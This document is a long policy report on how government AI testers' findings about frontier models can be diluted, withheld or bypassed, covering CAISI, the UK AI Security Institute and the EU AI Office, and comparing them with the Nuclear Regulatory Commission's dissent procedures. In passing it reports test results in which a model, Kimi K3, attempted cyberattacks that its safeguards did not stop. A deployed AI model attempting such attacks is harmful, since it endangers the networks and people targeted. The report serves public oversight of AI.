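# Independent Reporting Lines and Dissent Channels for Government AI Inspectors

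## Who inspects frontier AI for governments, and where can a finding be weakened?

Government AI inspectors test AI models, or examine the safety practices of the companies that develop them, for a government. They may be employees, contractors or secondees (staff on loan from another employer). They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Their findings are written technical judgments, for example that a model crosses a danger threshold.

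An inspector rarely decides what happens after a finding. The finding goes up a reporting line, the chain of people the inspector answers to, until it reaches a minister, an agency head or a president's staff. Anyone on that chain can change it, delay it or leave it out of the decision. Agencies that inspect nuclear reactors, spacecraft and medicines have faced this problem for decades. Safeguards include reporting lines to a legislature or a watchdog, formal procedures for recording disagreement, and laws against punishing officials who raise an alarm. How much of this protection AI inspectors need depends on who they are and what powers they hold.

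### The inspecting bodies and their powers

The main US inspecting body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, so its staff formally answer to NIST's director, then the Commerce Secretary, then the president. In the autumn of 2026 they were also asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

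CAISI's work depends on developers' consent. It makes voluntary agreements with them and leads unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities, prioritizing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for telling the public the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, write in *The U.S.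 Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant such access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time.

CAISI cannot compel a developer to do anything or block a release. No law obliges anyone in the federal government or at the companies even to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 and printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not change that. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, consults on the design of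 the process but has no named role in the decision about a particular model. The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing. The president could not have created such licensing by order alone because, as Just Security explained, it would need an existing or new statute.

The US government can still restrict a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that in June 2026 it issued an export-control directive restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after the launch. Export controls and model testing belong to different parts of the Commerce Department, so the officials who can stop a model are mostly not the ones who test models. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the testing framework built under the order is voluntary in name only. Outsiders can hardly check this,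 because the administration finalized the framework in August and had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown.

The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, or AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) (the name changed later), states that the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Developers share information with it voluntarily. AISI does, however, have six to eight times CAISI's funding, by the counts of Transformer and ABC News, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its access to American models is still not guaranteed. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US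 framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and works under a statute, the AI Act of 2024. The Act lets the Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The AI Office can also evaluate the model, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and the Commission can require access for the evaluation, including access to source code. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these rules.

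In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills defines supervision as strong powers to gather information combined with the discretion to act on it, for instance by delaying a deployment. By that definition, CAISI and AISI are testers, and only the AI Office is part of a supervisor. But the Commission holds the most important powers, so an evaluator's finding can still be weakened as it is passed up to the Commission.

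### The path of a finding

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model on 20 simulated break-ins to a defended corporate network. Her office considers a model dangerous if it succeeds on at least half, and this one succeeds on 12. Offices differ in their procedures, but the result goes through much the same stages in each: a draft, a review by managers, clearance by other agencies, a decision, and perhaps a published report.

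A finding can be weakened before it is drafted. If a developer allows one week of testing when the evaluator wanted four, that limits what the evaluator can find. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern about the 30-day window, which may be too short to reveal some risks.

The evaluator then writes that the model passes the threshold for autonomous intrusion. This finding is most easily weakened during managerial review. A manager can change "passes" to "approaches", move the 12 out of 20 result to an appendix, and describe the finding in the summary for senior readers as "improved performance on some cyber tasks". The manager can also ask for another round of tests, which is sometimes good science and sometimes a way to delay the finding until after the release date, or reassign the evaluator so that somebody less attached to the result finishes the draft. An evaluator who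 expects any of this may well write the weaker sentence herself, leaving no earlier version for anyone to find.

The draft then goes through clearance, in which other agencies with a stake in the subject read it and each gives its concurrence, the sign-off that an agency collects before it issues a document. American AI testing can involve many such readers. According to NIST, the interagency taskforce that CAISI leads on national security risks had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Each reader can bargain over wording, and a slow one can hold up the process. Any agency with the authority can also classify the finding. That may be justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network is partly a set of instructions. But classification also limits the readership to people with security clearances, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that national-security designations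 expand when nobody has defined them in advance. They recommend deciding from the start which parts of a result will be public, which will go only to the developer and which will be secret.

At the decision stage, the most common failure may be that the decision-maker never sees the finding, sees it too late, or has no reason to care about it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government cut off access, yet Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the outcome.

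The last stage is publication, which is optional. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, according to Transformer, though assessments of Chinese models have continued to appear on NIST's list. Findings can also be published in a system card, a document in which a developer describes the tests on its own model, but the developer decides what the card says. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used theirs to list weaknesses that AISI found.

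### Dilution, correction and policy choice

Some changes to a finding are legitimate, since a superior who doubts a test may be right. A system that treated every edit as an abuse would be unworkable. Frontier testing is new, and Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models that score near the top, results often come without any stated uncertainty, and a model may change after the test. The UK government acknowledged at AISI's founding that evaluations may not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities.

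Suppose the evaluator's superior checks the logs for the 12 successes out of 20 and concludes that in five of them the model found the solution on a public website instead of working it out. Excluding those five tasks lowers the score to 7 out of 15, or 47 percent, which is below the threshold. If the logs support this conclusion, the superior has corrected the finding, and the evaluator should accept the correction.

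If the superior finds nothing wrong with the test and leaves the score alone, but changes "passes" to "approaches" because the minister is about to announce an investment by the developer, the superior has diluted the finding. Dilution means altering, delaying or withholding a technical judgment for reasons unrelated to whether it is true or safe to disclose.

The superior may also leave the score and the sentence unchanged but clear the model anyway, because network defenders need it and a foreign rival will have the same abilities within months. This is a policy choice, possibly a terrible one, but in a democracy it belongs to people who answer to voters or to a legislature. An inspector who lost the argument has not been censored. The choice is legitimate because the finding stays intact and the person who made the decision takes responsibility for the risk.

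In practice, correction is hard to tell from dilution because a superior who wants to dilute a finding will usually offer a technical reason. It can help to ask whether the superior would have objected to the same flaw if it had made the model look safer than it is, and whether they put their reason in writing, where the evaluator could answer it. Neither check is conclusive, but a written record at least gives a third person something to judge.

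The threshold is a harder case because choosing it involves a judgment about how much danger is tolerable. An official who raises it from half of the tasks to 65 percent can make a finding disappear without editing it. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold is classified, and the NSA's director both helps set it and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch an error. The secrecy would also hide a deliberate change to the threshold.

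### Where the pressure comes from

Developers influence inspectors mainly by controlling access to their models. Where testing is voluntary, a company embarrassed by an inspector may provide its next model late or not at all. It can also invoke its non-disclosure agreement or offer inspectors jobs. Wills counts the gap between public and private salaries among the reasons supervisors grow too deferential to an industry. But developers sometimes support stronger inspection. ABC News reported that OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

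Inside government, officials can put pressure on inspectors through budgets, assignments, promotions and permission to publish. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government, and also tasks it with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That mandate gives CAISI reasons to go easy on American models, even without any corrupt motive. An administration that dislikes a particular developer can also press for a harsher finding. In April 2026, the White House removed a newly chosen CAISI director after four days, which Transformer linked partly to hostility towards Anthropic, the director's former employer.

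Closeness to power can help an inspector as well as threaten its findings. ABC News reported that some critics of CAISI's new White House ties worry that officials could alter or mute its findings, while others argue that the ties could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both could be right. AISI's influence comes partly from its leaders' closeness to the prime minister, and an inspector too distant to be pressured may also be ignored.

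Pressure from companies and pressure from superiors call for different remedies. Guaranteed access, public funding and rules on later employment protect inspectors against companies, but not against a superior who weakens their findings. Company pressure can also come through the government. If a chief executive telephones a minister and the minister telephones the testers, the evaluator receives what looks like an ordinary instruction from above.

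### Three kinds of safeguard

Against pressure from above, governments have tried giving officials another reporting line, recording their dissent, and protecting them personally.

Another reporting line deals with delay and non-publication by taking the finding around the superior who is holding it. The strongest version is a direct-reporting clause, a law requiring an official to send a report to the legislature without prior approval by superiors. A milder version sends the finding to an inspector general, an official inside a US agency who audits and investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. Such a line can also carry a classified finding if the recipients hold security clearances. It helps less if the first review already softened the wording, because the legislature then receives the softened version.

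Recorded dissent addresses that earlier stage. A dissent channel is a formal procedure through which staff record disagreement and receive a reasoned answer. In a non-concurrence, a reviewer refuses to sign off on a draft, and the refusal is sent with the draft to the person who decides. The evaluator in the example would attach a page stating that the model succeeded on 12 tasks, that the threshold was 10, and that "approaches" is therefore wrong. Her superior would have to reply, which would be little burden if the correction was sound. A differing professional opinion comes later and challenges a position the agency has already adopted. Both procedures normally leave the final decision with the agency's leaders, who may proceed despite the dissent.

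Safeguards for individual inspectors address reassignment, dismissal and the self-censorship that comes from fearing them. Removal protection allows an official to be dismissed only for stated causes or after a stated procedure. Protected-disclosure law forbids retaliation against someone who reports wrongdoing or danger. Neither ensures that a finding reaches anyone, but the other safeguards depend on both, since a dissent channel is of little use to staff who expect to lose their jobs for using it.

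None of these covers decisions that officials make without asking the inspectors. A duty to obtain a finding and answer it in writing before deciding would address this. Executive Order 14409 imposes no such duty for CAISI's tests.

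## What has happened to the findings of government AI testers so far?

Between April and November 2026, the Trump administration replaced CAISI's director, told the center to stop publishing its model assessments, restricted two frontier models with little apparent use of CAISI's tests, and drew the center's staff closer to the White House. Much of what the public knows about this comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, and their accounts conflict in places.

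### Leaders, money and staff

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI. He was out after four days. The department played down the change. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall instead, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration, having refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

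The two accounts differ on the motive and on whether Burns had really started the job. Neither involves a test result, and Burns had hardly had time to produce one, so no finding was suppressed. But CAISI's staff learned that the White House could remove their director within days, apparently because of a former employer.

Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI. He still held both jobs on November 8, when ABC News carried an Associated Press story on the center. So for at least three months, CAISI had no director whose only job was to run it and argue for its results.

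CAISI is also small. Congress gives it $10 million a year. In 2026 it had about $15 million, according to Transformer, because it could add half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. At the end of September, NIST listed the team that designs tests for AI agents and the team that manages agreements with developers as not hiring. Transformer still counted the center's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington, so a lack of expertise probably does not explain why their findings have not mattered.

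### The order to stop publishing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who heads a White House office. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's account.

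The order had already shifted responsibility away from CAISI by giving the job of building a classified test of models' cyber abilities to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Some officials told the Journal that this gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The new agencies may also be less able to do it. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks outside banking.

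The pause was supposed to be temporary, but the order will limit publication even after the pause ends. Results from a classified test stay secret unless someone releases them, and the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Even if CAISI regains permission to publish, it could still be unable to disclose the most important cyber results.

CAISI has continued to publish some work, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST has posted the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on June 16, a week after the reported pause. An item on its successor, GLM-5.3, followed after that model's release in August. CAISI has also issued practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)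 announced a draft that CAISI released for comment on November 24. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI, and uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.) The draft gives guidance on how to test models but does not assess any particular model.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), released on July 23, gives the clearest view of what CAISI may still publish. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The comparison group, identified only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", reached 28.5 steps.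 Readers can therefore see how dangerous two named Chinese models are, but they can't tell which American models are considerably more capable.

It is harder to judge how much the public lost in June. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for publishing results, and much of its best-known public work was already about Chinese systems, so it may have had few reports on American models ready to release. But the pause prevented it from releasing any just as those models were becoming much better at breaking into networks.

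### The decision on Fable and Mythos

On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models down. This was the government's most forceful action against a frontier model so far, so it is the best available test of whether a government tester's findings influence high-stakes decisions.

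The testers' findings seem to have counted for little. The Brennan Center attributes the directive to another company's tip that foreign adversaries could exploit a loophole in the models' safeguards. That company was probably Amazon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Somebody briefed Fall on the abilities of the model, which his office had apparently just tested. But none of the seven officials Politico listed as having weighed in on the White House's first response were from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer found CAISI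 similarly marginal when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

CAISI's results on Fable are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials accepted a finding or overrode one. The tests may have confirmed the loophole, with officials quietly relying on them. Or they may have shown that the loophole was minor, and officials went ahead with the decision anyway.

Politics also limited what testers could find. An earlier draft of the June order gave the government 90 days with a new model. According to the Brennan Center, Trump rejected that draft over worries that it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days. The center could not tell what would happen if the tests were unfinished after 30 days. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could presumably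 release the model anyway.

### Two letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter dated June 26, which his office released on June 30 as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. He argued on competitive grounds that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had used its public reports to warn buyers away from insecure Chinese models. Both reports he cited were about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would still allow some findings to be kept secret.

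Budd addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who formally oversees CAISI, received a copy.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked for a specific justification, by September 1, for the departures of Burns and Fall, the blocking of model assessments, and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements. In May, the Commerce Department had taken a section on its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft off its website without explanation. Khanna described both directors as ousted, but the evidence does not establish that Fall was.

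When test findings are published, members of Congress can question officials about them. In another question, Khanna quoted the joint report's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and asked Lutnick how he responded to it. No member could use CAISI's work to ask the same about Fable 5, because CAISI had published no findings on that model.

The administration has explained little in public. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI in November, the White House did not respond to specific questions. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

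### The case for secrecy

The officials behind the pause had a serious argument. According to the Journal's account in Gizmodo, the pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic evidently shared this concern, since it at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations. If the June tip was right, the models' safeguards had a flaw that attackers could exploit, and a public report on it would help them find it. Even a test score published without details can help an attacker choose a model.

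But this argument does not explain what CAISI went on to publish. Its report on Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. According to the report, the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. If published findings guide attackers, a model that anyone can download and nobody can recall is about the worst one to publish findings on. The government published the report anyway, presumably because defenders needed the warning, just as they need warnings about American models.

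Some explanations for the difference are less troubling. American developers hand over their models under non-disclosure agreements and can fix a flaw privately once they hear of it, while Chinese developers have no such arrangement with CAISI. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But a wish to spare American companies embarrassment would produce the same pattern, and no public evidence rules it out. The joint report shows that testers can publish scores and error margins without providing instructions for an attack, which weakens the case for withholding everything about American models but not the case for withholding details.

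### The case for moving closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where officials made decisions on AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Information. The request that staff report informally to a White House office became public in November, when two former officials described it to the Associated Press.

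The events of June lend this some support. Fall was in technical meetings while cabinet members and White House aides settled the matter, and a tester who worked in the building might have shown them a result in time.

One detail in the Reuters story weakens the hope that ties to the White House would give CAISI influence. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, around April. This claim rests on a single unnamed official, though it would explain why Budd wrote to those two men. If it is true, CAISI already had a line into the White House when the government restricted Fable and Mythos, and its tests still made little visible difference. One of its two new managers was also among the officials who told it to stop publishing. By November, the center's regular appropriation still didn't include the extra money that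 supporters had hoped for.

The stronger objection to an informal reporting line is that it leaves no trail. If a NIST director tells an evaluator to change a sentence, an investigator or a congressional committee can at least question the director as the evaluator's formal superior. If the request comes from a White House aide with no official place in the chain of command, it is much less clear who gave the order, or whether it was an order at all.

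### Has anyone rewritten a finding?

The two letters and the reporting on CAISI contain documented cases of officials withholding reports, bypassing testers and replacing directors, but none of an official rewriting one of the center's findings.

The AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party talking points. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results in its latest assessments. Someone may have cut the results, or CAISI may not have run the tests. According to the report on Kimi K3, testers could run only a selection of cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. That might explain one missing result, but hardly a general change of practice.

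No rewrite of an evaluator's findings has been documented, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. To prove one, an outsider would need both the evaluator's draft and the final version, and CAISI no longer publishes final versions for American models. Staff could compare the two, but the former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. A superior who can block a report also has less need to edit it. Still, the charge that officials have falsified CAISI's science is unproven, and people who want to protect inspectors would do better to start from the withholding of reports, which is documented.

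### How AISI compares

The British institute has no more power to compel anyone than CAISI does, so the contrast gives some idea of how widely practices can vary between testers with similar powers.

AISI has published results on American models by name. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared within weeks of Anthropic announcing the model in April. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, a kind that no model could complete a year earlier. It was also the first model to finish a test called "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. The joint report in July used the same test but did not name the American models. The British evaluation predates the American pause, so it does not show whether AISI could publish as freely afterwards,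 at least about models it reaches with American cooperation. AISI has continued to publish on Chinese models and has since released its own results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI's findings also reach the public through developers' system cards. The cards for GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but, as Transformer pointed out, none from CAISI. The companies may have left some vulnerabilities out, but AISI's work is at least visible enough for somebody to check it against the model.

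Money explains part of this. Transformer and ABC News give different figures for AISI's funding advantage, but these roughly agree once the American loan is taken into account, and they put the British budget at 80 to 90 million dollars. AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 it took on as interim director the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service. AISI has so far kept publishing while being close to power, which is some evidence that such closeness need not end publication.

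Transformer concludes that AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. It cites partnerships, personnel and contributions to regulation, but no decision that ministers changed because of an AISI finding. Britain has faced nothing quite like the June decision on Fable.

There also seems to be no public account of who clears AISI's reports before publication, or of what happens when an official objects to one. Because the institute is part of a government department, a minister could presumably order a pause like the American one. Some members of Congress want to put CAISI into statute, partly to protect it from such orders.

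## How does the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handle staff dissent, and does it work?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian nuclear reactors. Up to five commissioners, appointed by the president, head the agency, and an executive director for operations runs the staff. Like AI evaluators, NRC inspectors report their findings through managers who may disagree with them. The NRC has detailed written rules for handling such disagreements and has used them long enough to leave a record.

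Under these rules, a dissenter can get a reasoned written answer from a senior manager but cannot veto the decision. The manager who answers is usually responsible for the position being challenged. The agency has been cutting back the procedure since 2025, so parts that another agency might want to copy may no longer be in force.

### The open door and the non-concurrence

The NRC expects staff to talk to their supervisors before they file anything. These talks have no deadline and don't have to be recorded in writing. Under the agency's open-door policy, an employee can also take any work-related concern to any manager other than their immediate supervisor.

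The first formal step is the non-concurrence. Under the NRC's directive (2020), an employee may file one on a draft document if they wrote it, contributed to it, were assigned to review it, or must sign off on it. Contractors, commissioners, and staff in confidential or policy-making posts may not file. Almost any draft qualifies, including an inspection report, but personnel decisions are excluded, and accusations of misconduct go to the inspector general.

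The employee fills in a form with the reasons for the objection and a proposed alternative, normally within five business days of announcing the objection. A program manager in the NRC's Office of Enforcement checks that the employee is eligible and must explain any refusal in writing. The employee's supervisor then reads the form and may join the objection. The case then goes to an "approver", normally the senior executive one level above the person who will sign the document. The approver picks a coordinator, who agrees on a summary of the issues with the employee and consults the other people involved. If the employee has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator writes it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.

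The steps after an objection is filed give the procedure most of its force. The whole package, including the objection, goes back to everyone on the sign-off list, and anyone who has already agreed may withdraw their agreement. Except in rare circumstances, the document cannot go out until the approver has signed the form. The form must accompany any document sent to the executive director or the commissioners. If the AI evaluator in the earlier example had worked under these rules, everyone who had to sign the draft would have read her page about the 12 successes before the word "approaches" became official.

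The employee has no say in who the approver or the coordinator is, and the approver is the signer's boss. The signer and the approver decide together whether the document will mention the objection. If the employee ends up agreeing with the document, it does not mention the objection, though the form stays on file.

An employee who disagrees with a document can also ask to leave its sign-off list. The agency then deletes their name from the document and does not count this as a non-concurrence. This suits employees who want to avoid a dispute, but it could also suit a manager who doesn't want an objection on file. The directive forbids managers from taking people off the list to stop them from filing a non-concurrence.

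### The differing professional opinion

Staff can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO, once the agency has set out its position in a signed and dated document. Under the NRC (2023) directive, employees and contractors may file one, but commissioners and policy-making staff may not. A DPO can address technical, legal or policy issues. Someone who lost a non-concurrence can file a DPO on the same point once the document is out, but nobody can use a DPO to reopen an issue the program has already settled for them unless they have significant new information.

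The filer has to explain the agency's position, how their own view differs, what could happen if the agency does not change course, and how urgent, serious and complex the matter is. A filer who fears exposure can ask a manager to submit the form and relay messages, though the agency warns in the directive that this may not always keep the filer's name secret. The program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement decide whether to accept the case.

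A panel, normally of three people, then studies the dissent. The filer has the most influence at this stage, because they can list candidates and the panel should normally include one of them. The chair must be a senior executive or senior adviser, normally from another office, and can never be the filer's supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, panel members should not have helped form the disputed position. The program manager settles the membership with the filer, the enforcement director, and the official who will decide the case.

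The panel agrees with the filer on a summary of the issues, reads records, interviews people and can consult outside experts. It should ignore the filer's motives and qualifications. The panel only advises, and the decision normally belongs to the head of the office or region that issued the disputed document, or to a deputy. That official may therefore be reviewing their own office's work, but by then the panel has put its view in writing and the filer has a copy.

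Under the 2023 rules, an employee whose dissent was rejected could appeal within 15 business days to the executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reported to them. Contractors could not appeal. Whoever heard the appeal could choose how to review it, without a new panel, and their decision was final.

Filers can ask the agency to publish their case, but managers decide whether to do so. The official who decided the DPO makes the final decision on which parts of the file to release, after consulting the agency's lawyers where necessary. Staff can look up closed cases on an internal website, and outsiders can request the files under the Freedom of Information Act. If a public DPO concerns a document on which the NRC has asked for public comment, the Federal Register notice must mention the DPO.

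Both directives forbid reprisal and warn that managers who retaliate may be disciplined. They also tell managers not to count a DPO against anyone in a performance review, and not to blame a non-concurring employee when a document is late. A filer who faces reprisal anyway can file a grievance, go to the inspector general, or complain to the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that investigates retaliation against whistleblowers. The directives therefore rely mostly on other bodies to enforce their protections. Filers must still carry out the work that follows from a decision they think is wrong.

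### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon faults

The best-known DPO came from Michael Peck, who was the NRC's senior resident (on-site) inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast. In 2008 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, discovered the Shoreline fault less than a mile offshore. The company later found that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than 0.4 g, or 40 percent of the acceleration of gravity. The plant's license required the reactors to be able to shut down safely after an earthquake that produced shaking of up to 0.4 g.

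Peck concluded that the plant was operating outside its license and should stop until someone showed that its equipment would survive. Senior NRC officials disagreed, mainly over which benchmark the license required rather than how hard the ground might shake. The license also included a separate evaluation of a larger earthquake, on the Hosgri fault, at 0.75 g, and the expected shaking from the newly studied faults was below that. Peck replied that the Hosgri evaluation used more forgiving engineering assumptions, so passing it did not prove that the plant met the stricter test.

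Peck filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in early 2012. When that did not change the agency's position, he filed a DPO in July 2013. The panel rejected his argument, as did the office director in May 2014, and Peck appealed. In August the Associated Press reported on the dissent, which the NRC had not made public. In September the executive director rejected the appeal and the agency released the case file. By then Peck was an instructor at an NRC training center.

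Outsiders can use the file to judge the reasoning on both sides, which no one can do for a disputed test of an AI model. But Peck waited about 14 months for a final answer to his DPO, and the reactors ran the whole time. If he had been right, the procedure would have left people near the plant exposed to the danger for more than a year after a trained inspector reported it in writing.

Dissent has sometimes changed what the agency did, though even more slowly. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to rules that let plants keep running with cracked steam generator tubes, the thin pipes that separate radioactive water from the water that drives the turbines. In 2001 members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing group of experts who advise the commissioners, reviewed the case in place of an ordinary panel. They found merit in several of his concerns,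 and the NRC added work on them to its plans but did not withdraw the rules.

### A dissent over what counts as a finding

A recent case bears more directly on inspectors' findings, and the public knows much less about it. In February 2026, Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the commissioners to approve changes that, together with others they had already accepted, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). He also proposed changing the test inspectors use to decide whether a problem is "more than minor" and should be recorded as a finding. Companies would still have to correct the problems that inspectors did not record.

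The change would affect only findings of very low safety significance, but the NRC told Congress in July 2025 that these make up about 99 percent of all findings. The test therefore determines whether much of what inspectors notice is recorded.

A staff member filed a non-concurrence against the new test. King reported this in his summary to the commissioners and enclosed both the objection and the response to it. The paper was due for release within ten working days, except for that enclosure. Herrera (2026) informed King in *Staff Requirements* that the commissioners had approved the change on March 25.

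King had a reasonable argument. Inspectors in different regions had applied the old test differently, and several reviews between 2015 and 2023 had raised the problem. But a higher threshold can also hide findings, as it can with the danger thresholds for AI models, and the objection might have helped outsiders tell whether that was happening here. The procedure served its main purpose, which was to put the dissent in front of the people with the power to decide, but it did very little for anyone else.

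In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about the changes the agency is making under Executive Order 14300, along with management's responses. President Trump signed the order, which calls for a broad reform of the NRC, in May 2025. The lawmakers could request these documents because the NRC keeps its staff's objections on file, and there might have been no records to request if staff had only spoken to their managers.

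### What filers and managers complain about

In *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) studied how the procedures work from inside the office that runs them. He drew on earlier surveys and reviews, including the inspector general's 2010 audit of non-concurrence. He also interviewed senior managers from headquarters and every region, people who had filed or handled cases, and employees who answered an agency-wide call for comments. Outside input came from power companies, their trade association, the Energy Department and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC. The project collected more than 400 concerns and 200 suggestions.

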